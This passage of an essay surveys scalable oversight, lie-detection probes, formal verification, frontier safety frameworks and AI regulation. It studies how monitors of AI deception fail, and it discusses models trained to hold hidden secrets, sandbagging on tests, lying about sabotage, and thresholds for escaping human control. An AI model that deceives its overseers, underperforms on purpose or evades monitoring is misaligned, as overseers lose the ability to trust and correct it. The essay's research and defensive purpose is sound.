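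Adding a critic largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of that gap, and accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. But the researchers had to limit the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge was biased towards long answers, a kind of weakness that a judge's overall rating wouldn't reveal.

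People can be useful judges even when they start out badly informed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known technologies, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who picked the true statement out of two from 41.3% to 57.6%. Reading a one-sided consultancy didn't help. The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

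Debate helped some AI judges and hurt others. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72% to 48%. Gemma began with more correct answers than the people did, so knowing a subject and judging arguments about it seem to be different skills. Variety helped here too. When seven AI judges discussed a debate they had read, their accuracy rose from 58% to 64% if the panel mixed different models and simulated personas, but it didn't rise if all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

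### Teams of people and AI

If people and AI are good at different things, a team of both should be able to outperform either alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports this result in fact-checking. The AI system judged 1,918 sentences with 87.7% accuracy, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

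Showing people the evidence the AI had found, but not its verdict, raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as people got better at the task, so a division of labour that works today may need to change later.

This success has been hard to repeat on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined people's answers with GPT-5-mini's and gained only 0.4 points over the AI alone. They also tried decomposition, splitting the questions where the AI was least confident into parts. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but not on three tests of detecting deception. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being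 deceptive. That is a serious limitation for a safety method, because deception may be visible only in the conversation as a whole.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much there is to gain. On 3,957 questions related to safety, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. People were right on 12.7% of the questions where Sonnet was wrong, counted as a share of all questions. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would therefore score

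$$65.3\% + 12.7\% = 78.0\%$$

The models' errors also overlapped more with each other than with people's errors. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and 0.41 between people and a model. For now, adding a person to a team seems to bring more variety than adding another leading model.

But nobody knew in advance which questions to give to people. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models and ways of measuring confidence. Even with the best selection rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two was more accurate. AI assistance made the problem worse. Unaided people correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, but people who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet correctly answered only 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed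 the loss.

### Specialists who can only rule things out

Human expertise is uneven too, and Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use this in a method for overseeing AI, described in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure the problem isn't the heart. Suppose an AI system chooses among $K$ possible diagnoses, each from a different speciality. For each case, the researchers ask one randomly chosen specialist whether the diagnosis from their field is correct. If the specialist says no, that rules out one answer.

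If the AI's accuracy is $A$, it is wrong in a share $1 - A$ of cases, and one in $K - 1$ of its wrong answers will be the one that the specialist ruled out. The share of cases in which it avoids the ruled-out answer is therefore

$$q = 1 - \frac{1 - A}{K - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

If there are four possible diagnoses, an AI that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time is 70% accurate. Measuring accuracy this way takes about 3.9 times as many judgements as using the correct diagnoses, but no one has to be able to solve the whole case. The method only needs specialists who are reliable in their own fields, not an overseer who is stronger or weaker overall.

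The estimate is still an average, so it could hide a kind of case in which the AI is usually wrong. Developers could look for such weak spots by planting known errors in each domain and recording how many the overseers catch. Elasky and colleagues similarly suggest checking, before relying on debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. Both checks require problems with known answers, which are scarcest where AI is furthest ahead of people.

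## Do interpretability and formal verification need general intelligence?

Overseers would depend less on problems with known answers if they could look inside an AI system or prove that the software it writes is safe. Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour. In formal verification, people or AI systems write mathematical proofs about what a program will do. Researchers in both fields study something that already exists, so they don't have to predict whether AI will become generally intelligent.

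### Features and circuits

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into an output. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something recognisable, such as French text or a negative statement. A circuit is a group of connections through which some features produce others. To find a feature, researchers can compare the activations for inputs with and without some property. They then remove or strengthen the pattern they found and see whether the output changes. If a model still writes perfect French without the supposed French feature, the pattern probably accompanies French text without helping to produce it.

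Interpretability methods also work on a network that only reads handwritten digits. They assume that the network has some structure people can find, but not that its abilities are broad or come from one source. They could help test whether a model's abilities do come from one source. Finding that it uses the same circuits for law, physics and programming would support that idea, while finding unrelated circuits would count against it.

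Some researchers hope for more than an understanding of one network at a time, and those hopes do assume some common structure.

### One probe for every lie

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a network's activations. One way to build a probe for lies is to average the activations over many lies, do the same for honest answers, and subtract:

$$d = \bar z_{\text{lies}} - \bar z_{\text{honest}}, \qquad \text{score}(z) = z \cdot d$$

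Here $z$ is the list of activations for a new answer, and a higher score means the answer looks more like a lie. Developers want to train a probe on harmless lies, such as false statements about geography, and use it to catch a model that lies about sabotaging their work. This works only if lies produce similar activations in the model whatever they are about.

Recent results on whether probes can detect lies unlike their training examples vary widely. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on a small model's lies about one school subject and tested them on lies about other subjects. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds, and tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. *Probing and Steering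 for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on deception unlike their training examples. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a benchmark that includes false denials of knowledge, where a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question although it does.

The table gives each probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5, and anything lower means the probe tends to score lies below honest answers.

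| Study | Training examples | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rift* | Lies about geography | Lies about science and history | 1.00 |
| *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Other deception | Unfamiliar deception | 0.57–0.72 |
| Ying and colleagues | True and false statements | Sycophantic lies | About 0.55 |
| Al Zami and colleagues | Statements made under instructions to lie or be honest | False denials of knowledge | 0.12 |

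The probe may have achieved its perfect score by learning to recognise a template that the lies shared. An AUROC of 0.7 is also of limited practical use. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, the five probes caught between 2% and 8% of the deceptive ones.

A probe can do worse than guessing. For example, one activation might rise by 1 whenever a model lies, while another might rise by 2 when the model lies to flatter someone and fall by 2 when it falsely claims not to know something. Both would be 0 for honest answers.

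| Probe trained on | $d$ | Score for flattery | Score for false ignorance | Score for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery only | (1, 2) | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Both kinds of lie | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The flattery probe ranks every false plea of ignorance below every honest answer, even though the model has an activation that identifies both kinds of lie. So a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the model has no general pattern for lying. Ying and colleagues similarly found that, in a real model, a probe trained on all their domains together did well on all of them. They conclude that models contain both general and specialised patterns for truth. Strengthening the specialised patterns made the model favour correct answers more, while strengthening the general one slightly worsened its performance. The general pattern may therefore be a good sign of truthfulness without helping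 to cause it.

There may be better ways to find the general pattern. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, had a language model pick out the components of the activations that seemed to represent deception in the abstract. A probe restricted to those components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and an ideal one on a test about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

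### Lies that come from training

In most of these experiments, researchers ask or pressure a model to lie. The lies that matter most for safety would come from a model that had acquired a hidden aim in training. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have secrets. One believed the user was a woman and wrote French with feminine endings, but denied knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues confirmed the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning.

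Three detectors that didn't read this reasoning had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on prompted lies, counting lies and honest answers equally. On the trained lies, their median accuracies fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing would score 50%. A language model that read the reasoning reached 82%, partly because the researchers had selected secrets that showed up in it. Cooney and colleagues also corrected a calibration error in a well-known earlier result. The probe in that result had reportedly caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest answers, but after the correction it caught 73.2% of lies.

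The models' activations contain more information about lying than the probes from Cooney and colleagues detected. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used a probe that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, and got a median AUROC of 0.94 on similar lies, compared with 0.75 for the best of the earlier probes. The probe's design explains only part of the difference. Researchers trained both probes separately for each model, so the improvement is little evidence of whether one probe could work across all models.

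How much this matters depends on what a developer wants from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as a 95% probability that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far from achievable. A developer can pursue the weak hope with a separate probe for each kind of lie. The strong hope requires a probe that works on kinds of lies for which nobody has collected examples, so deception must have a common pattern. This doesn't assume general intelligence, because a sales bot with one narrow job could have a single pattern for all its lies, while a model with very broad abilities could have dozens.

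### Do different networks learn the same concepts?

Interpretability would also take much less work if different models had the same features, because researchers could apply what they learned from one model to the next. Al Zami and colleagues tested four models for a difference in activations between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as those about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial of knowledge into the model's reply each time, then subtracted the average activations for one set of questions from those for the other to get a "knowledge direction". This direction distinguished lies from honest denials in the same words on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The fourth model might represent knowledge differently, or it might just need a different method.

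The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth developed, gives a reason to expect different learners to find the same concepts. On this view, an abstraction is a summary of the information about one part of the world that is still relevant far away. Gravity provides an easy example. Two one-kilogram balls sit two metres apart, and an observer in line with them is $r$ metres from their midpoint. Leaving out the gravitational constant, their pull on the observer is

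$$\frac{1}{(r-1)^2} + \frac{1}{(r+1)^2} \approx \frac{2}{r^2}$$

The right-hand side treats the balls as one two-kilogram object. This underestimates the pull by 55% at two metres but by 0.03% at 100 metres, so an observer at 100 metres needs only the total mass and the midpoint. This summary would be useful to any system that learned to predict gravity from that distance, whatever its design.

If much of the world is like this, people and AI systems may share many concepts, and researchers could look for familiar ones, such as honesty, inside a model. But the best summary depends on what a learner observes and has to predict. The observer two metres away, for example, needs to know where each ball is. Representing honesty wouldn't help a network predict protein structures. Honesty might also be a less natural summary than "what people like to hear", which would make it harder to build lie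 detectors.

The evidence for shared concepts is suggestive at best. Language models make increasingly similar mistakes as they get more capable, which could be because they are converging on the same concepts, but could also be because they learn from much of the same text. The hypothesis is about the world's structure and what learners represent, so it doesn't require a universal process of intelligence. A pluralist could accept that ants and people both keep track of the direction home but deny that they do it in the same way.

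### Proving things about programs

A test shows that a program works on the inputs somebody tried. If a program takes a single 64-bit number, testing every input at a billion a second would take 585 years. Formal verification covers every permitted input at once. Someone writes a specification that states mathematically what the program must do, and someone proves that the program satisfies it.

The specification has to capture what people want. If the specification for a program that sorts names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

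A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof-writing an excellent job for language models, because the checker rejects invalid proofs however much nonsense a model produces. The model needs only one particular skill, writing proofs, and a model that lacks it usually produces no proof rather than a false one. This is the ideal case for overseeing a stronger system, since the checker can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

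Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude used this skill on 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned 239 of these tests into claims that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Similar proofs used to take experts years, but this work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

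The proofs apply only to the 239 entry points, not to everything the libraries can do. An image library that showed the wrong picture without crashing would pass. The proofs also assume a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on other kinds of chip. The proofs are about software that Claude studied, so they establish nothing about how Claude itself will behave.

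A specification can require much more when people have already agreed on exactly what a program should do, but most software has no such standard. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report.

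### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of assurance from ordinary programs to AI systems and their effects on the world. They argue that testing can't rule out rare failures, or a system that recognises tests and behaves well only during them. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
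- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it won't.

The warehouse robot can illustrate all three. The specification is that the robot must never touch a person while it is moving. The world model assumes that people walk at up to 2 metres per second, that the robot travels at 2 metres per second and notices a person within half a second, and that it then takes one second to brake steadily to a stop. In the worst case, the robot and a person are heading straight for each other:

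$$\underbrace{(2+2)\times 0.5}_{\text{before braking}} + \underbrace{1}_{\text{robot while braking}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{person while robot brakes}} = 5 \text{ metres}$$

A robot that reacts to anyone within 5 metres therefore meets the specification. But if someone runs at 4 metres per second, the robot needs to react from 8 metres away. The proof is still valid, but the world model is wrong.

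Now suppose the company wants the robot's software to answer customers' medical questions too. "Never harm anyone" can no longer be translated simply into distances, and the world model has to predict what people will do after reading the software's advice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once or learning a range of them. Requirements from different domains can also conflict, as when protecting a customer's privacy would delay an ambulance. A system that works in 20 domains has 190 pairs of domains where such conflicts could arise.

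Keles (2026) makes a related point about ordinary software in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Correctness is fairly easy to define for a database and much harder for a user interface, just as engineers can specify a car's engine more exactly than the comfort of its seats. He would like people to name the verified properties instead of calling software "formally verified".

AI can help write specifications, but this is riskier than having it write proofs, because no checker can confirm that a specification means what people intended. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that translations from plain language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof for Google DeepMind's work on the messaging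 app Signal. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine. If those lines describe the wrong thing, the checker will still accept the proof.

This difficulty comes from a system's breadth, not its strength. A chess program can beat every human player, but the rules of chess fit on a few pages. A mediocre household assistant is much harder to specify. Guaranteed safe AI would therefore benefit if developers could meet people's needs with narrow systems, which is one argument for building them. Showing that general intelligence is not a coherent category wouldn't help by itself, because a bundle of unrelated skills needs as long a specification as a single general ability that covers the same tasks.

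Formal verification can still help with a broad AI system if the proofs are about the software around it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks verification of security properties ninth in importance, and includes properties of the infrastructure that AI systems run on. A rule such as "no data leaves this computer except through this channel" stays the same length however many skills the AI system acquires. A proof that the rule holds would need to cover the computer's settings as well as its code, since a configuration error gave Claude internet access in the security tests that went wrong. The rule also wouldn't stop the system from sending a persuasive message through the permitted channel.

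## Do capability tests and legal thresholds need a definition of AGI?

Proofs cover only a small part of what an AI system can do, so developers mostly rely on tests to decide how much protection a model needs. Many have published safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities in advance and describe the precautions the company will take if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

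### How a safety framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, such as by helping someone carry out a cyberattack. For each, it defines a critical capability level, the minimum set of abilities a model would need. Before first releasing a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" that test for those abilities. It also sets an alert threshold to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next assessment. A model that reaches the critical level needs stronger safeguards against misuse, protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a safety case (a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable).

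Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also start from named abilities, but the companies don't choose the same ones.

| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automating AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation or persuasion | No | Yes, as an exploratory threshold | No |
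| Escaping human control | Yes, for systems with sensitive access | Yes, at a lower level of risk | Under study |

None of these thresholds refers to AGI. They assume only that models have particular skills, which is the weakest of the four assumptions, so they suit systems with uneven abilities well. A model can reach the threshold for cyberattacks while remaining far below the one for biological weapons, and the developer can respond to each risk separately.

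OpenAI recently concluded that its model Astra needed stronger safeguards, without having to decide whether Astra was an AGI. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

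A threshold is less useful if nobody has decided what to do when a model crosses it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached that level, and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. The commentary also noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment. A model that was excellent at planning and deception but poor at hacking would not have triggered them.

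Choosing which abilities to include is also a judgement, and a framework based on particular skills can miss a danger that nobody listed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and left it to other company policies, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation.

### Deciding which models to test

Thorough testing takes a lot of resources, so developers fall back on overall ability to decide which models need it. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version of a model only if that version seems to have meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and if the improvement could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. It judges this by the model's origin and size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and may also run quicker versions of the dangerous-capability tests.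 Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

Screening like this assumes that abilities rise together. We can estimate how well it works if models' scores follow a bell curve. Suppose a dangerous level of hacking skill lies two standard deviations above the average model, and overall scores have a correlation of $r$ with hacking skill. The chance that a model with an average overall score is dangerous at hacking is

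$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

| Correlation | Chance that the average model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.68 | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.0002% |

The third row uses the median correlation that Epoch AI found between benchmarks in different categories. At that level, a developer that never tested average models would miss about one dangerous model in every 300 average ones. The real rate could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that nobody has specially trained the models in hacking or a closely related skill.

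Kimi K3.1 Pro, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in October 2026, shows the risk of relying on general scores. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Its score on Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. Its score on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws rose from 33.3% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The two tests use different scales, but nobody could have guessed the second result from the first, and Moonshot knew about it because it tested for hacking directly.

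Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also depends on an overall measure. A model can reach it if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". Suppose ten abilities normally improve by 2 points a year each, and automation raises this to 6 points for three of them. If all ten count equally, the average gain is 3.2 points, short of the 4 needed to double the rate. But if those three abilities carry half the weight, the average gain is 4 points and the model reaches the threshold.

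### When a model seems too weak to do harm

Google DeepMind treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches none of the company's thresholds, because such a model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute much to severe harm. Researchers call this an argument from inability. Anthropic likewise accepts that the first safety cases about sabotage by AI systems may rely heavily on the systems' limitations.

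A big advantage of these arguments is that they don't require anyone to know what a model is trying to do. They can also work for a very uneven model, since one missing ability is enough to prevent a harm that requires it. But the developer has to know that the ability is missing and that the model can't compensate for it.

A model's failure on a test isn't always good evidence that it lacks the ability being tested. Google DeepMind gives models extra tools and computing power during tests because they may do better with them, and it warns that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company did. A model might also fail on purpose, which OpenAI lists as an area for research.

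Unevenness makes it especially risky to infer one weakness from another. If a person can't add fractions, we can be fairly sure that they can't do calculus. But when an AI model fails an easy task, we may learn almost nothing about whether it can do a harder one. A model that struggles to book a flight might still be able to break into the airline's computers. To argue that a model can't carry out an attack, developers need to directly test an ability that the attack requires. Once the model has all the required abilities, they have to rely on other safeguards, including some designed in case the model itself is untrustworthy.

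### The floor and the peaks

Morris and colleagues argue that developers should track general ability as well as particular dangers. They picture a model's abilities as a floor with peaks rising above it, and suggest treating levels of AGI as heights of the floor. They think safety frameworks concentrate on the peaks. They expect a higher floor to make dangerous peaks more likely, because specialised skills build on general ones, and to help a model combine skills into a complex plan. A model with a very low floor is less likely to have a serious impact even if it excels at mathematics, because it probably needs some memory and planning to do much with that skill. But developers who tracked only the floor could miss a sudden peak.

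This advice is sensible, but the floor is hard to define. If it means a model's worst ability, a single persistent weakness can hide improvement in every other ability. In the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's floor is no higher than GPT-4's, because both scored zero for storing long-term memories. An average, however, can hide a serious weakness.

Defining a separate floor for each danger seems better. A biological attack might require knowledge of pathogens, laboratory troubleshooting and long-term planning, so the floor would be the model's weakest ability among these. Unrelated weaknesses, such as an inability to tell jokes, wouldn't count. This keeps the useful part of the proposal, watching the supporting skills as well as the obviously dangerous ones, without requiring a measure of general intelligence. An overall score could still be an early sign that several floors are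 about to rise.

### Can developers remove one dangerous skill?

If dangerous skills are separable from useful ones, a developer can test for the dangerous skills and also leave material that teaches them out of training. Moonshot has now tried something close to the hypothetical case of a company that wants a model to be excellent at programming but bad at hacking.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot saw the model steadily improve at finding and exploiting flaws during its additional training. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both included. In the test, a model receives a program and a short hint and must find a way to run its own code on the target. The targets include recently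 disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel.

The published score counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, which can hide part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the chance $p$ of success on a single attempt would follow from

$$\text{score} = 1 - (1-p)^3$$

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
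| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 43% |

Removing the data therefore undid about 17% of the gain over Kimi K3 by the published measure, or 28% when measured per attempt. By either measure, most of the improvement in hacking remained. We would expect this on Thomson's theory, in which hacking and programming share many of their parts.

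The experiment isn't a clean test of whether the two skills are separable, though. Moonshot removed material only from the later stages of training, and Kimi K3 could already hack to some extent. Filtering from the beginning might have removed more of that ability. We would also need to know how much the removal weakened the model's ordinary programming.

Filtering has worked much better for biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data without material about biological threats. The models learned little about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they could still use dangerous information given in the prompt, so a model with a search engine might be able to look up what it hadn't learned.

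The difference is probably due in part to what the filters have to find. *Position* (2026) explains that simple keyword filters are good at removing specific facts. Removing an abstract concept takes a filter that uses a trained model. A text about a dangerous pathogen will often name it, but much of what a hacker needs to know appears in ordinary advice about fixing bugs.

The protection can also be temporary. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. James Black and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses that infect people. Anyone with a model's weights can try this, so it is a particular problem for open models. The UK AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse",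 according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

So researchers have to determine for each dangerous skill whether it can be separated from a model's other skills. If it can't, a developer can restrict access to the model or delay its release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing a model's weights because of the cybersecurity risk.

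### What the EU AI Act means by "general-purpose"

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union build on developers' frameworks. Legislators face the same problem as developers, since they can't require every small company to test every model for every danger.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses generality to decide which models to cover. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This requires breadth in one system, but not human-level ability or a single capacity behind all the tasks, so a machine made of many unrelated programs could qualify. "Significant" and "wide" have no exact boundary, so the European Commission's guidelines add a rough numerical test. Under these, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more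 than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can generate language, images or video.

The strictest duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

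Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the threshold, but the model's abilities don't change in any special way between the two. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold.

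Compute is a crude guide to danger. By the same formula, Evo 2 took about $2 \times 10^{24}$ calculations, and a specialised model of this kind could pose a biological risk without being general-purpose. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as the US government's science adviser accused Moonshot of doing with Kimi K3. The resulting model may then be more capable than its training compute suggests.

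But the presumption doesn't have to measure danger precisely, because it is only used to select models for a closer look. California's SB 53 similarly uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ calculations to decide which developers it covers. It then requires the largest of them to publish how they deal with specified catastrophic risks, including models that help with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Both laws use a vague category or arbitrary number to select who has to look for danger, then describe more specifically what they must look for.

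### Banning AGI or superintelligence

The definition matters more for a ban, because it determines what becomes illegal. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

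If a court took this definition literally, a system that was superhuman at hacking, persuasion and AI research might escape the ban because it was bad at reading maps. Replacing "essentially all" with "any" would ban chess programs. Any threshold in between requires listing tasks and deciding how many matter, which is the same problem that measures of general intelligence have.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, makes a more detailed proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Developers of such systems would face strict legal liability, while developers of systems that clearly lack at least one of the three would face lighter rules. AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow, could therefore continue under the lighter rules. A separate cap would prohibit training runs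 above $10^{27}$ calculations and systems that run at more than $10^{20}$ calculations a second.

The definition explains the proposal's purpose, but enforcement would rely mostly on the cap. This seems right to me. Laws often combine a vaguely defined offence with an exact limit. Dangerous driving has no clear boundary, and a speed limit of 70 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, but police can measure speed. Inspectors could similarly measure compute, even before anyone knew what the finished model could do.

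The cap would need to fall over time, because a fixed cap would gradually stop preventing what it was meant to prevent as algorithms improved. As an illustration in its policy, Anthropic supposes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, four years of progress would reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 81, from $10^{27}$ calculations to about $10^{25}$.

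| What triggers the rule | When authorities can check | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A system is AGI or superintelligence | After training, if they agree on a test | Dangerous systems with an obvious weakness |
| Training compute | Before or during training | Efficient and specialised models |
| A named dangerous ability | After at least some training | Dangers that nobody listed |
| A particular use | When someone puts the system to that use | Secret uses and unauthorised actions by the system |

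Rules about uses are the easiest to apply without a theory of intelligence. For example, the EU AI Act puts strict requirements on AI that screens job applicants, whether the underlying model is broad or narrow. Regulation by sector extends this approach and works well when the user is a bank or hospital that authorities can inspect, but it is little help against a criminal with a downloaded model.

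A compute cap depends on generality in a different way, because it works best if dangerous abilities mostly rise together as models get bigger. Limiting size will then hold them all back. If the abilities develop separately, the cap will block some harmless broad models and allow some dangerous narrow ones. Measurements so far suggest that abilities do tend to rise together, which gives the cap some support. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a reason not to rely on the cap alone, because additional training greatly improved its hacking without a new base model. Regulators would need to count that training towards the cap and still test for hacking before the developer published the weights.

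## Can unevenly skilled systems automate AI research and alignment research?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all set thresholds for automating AI research because automation could start the loop behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Researchers now often call this loop recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says this hasn't happened and may never happen.

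### One skill can be enough

Chalmers's version of the argument needs skill at designing AI and gains that don't shrink too fast. Suppose $A$ is that skill, starting at 1, and that it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^k$$

where $t$ is time in years and $k$ measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress.

| $k$ | Type of growth | $A$ after 0.9 years | $A$ after 0.99 years |
|---|---|---|---|
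| 0 | Steady | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 1 | Exponential | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | 10 | 100 |

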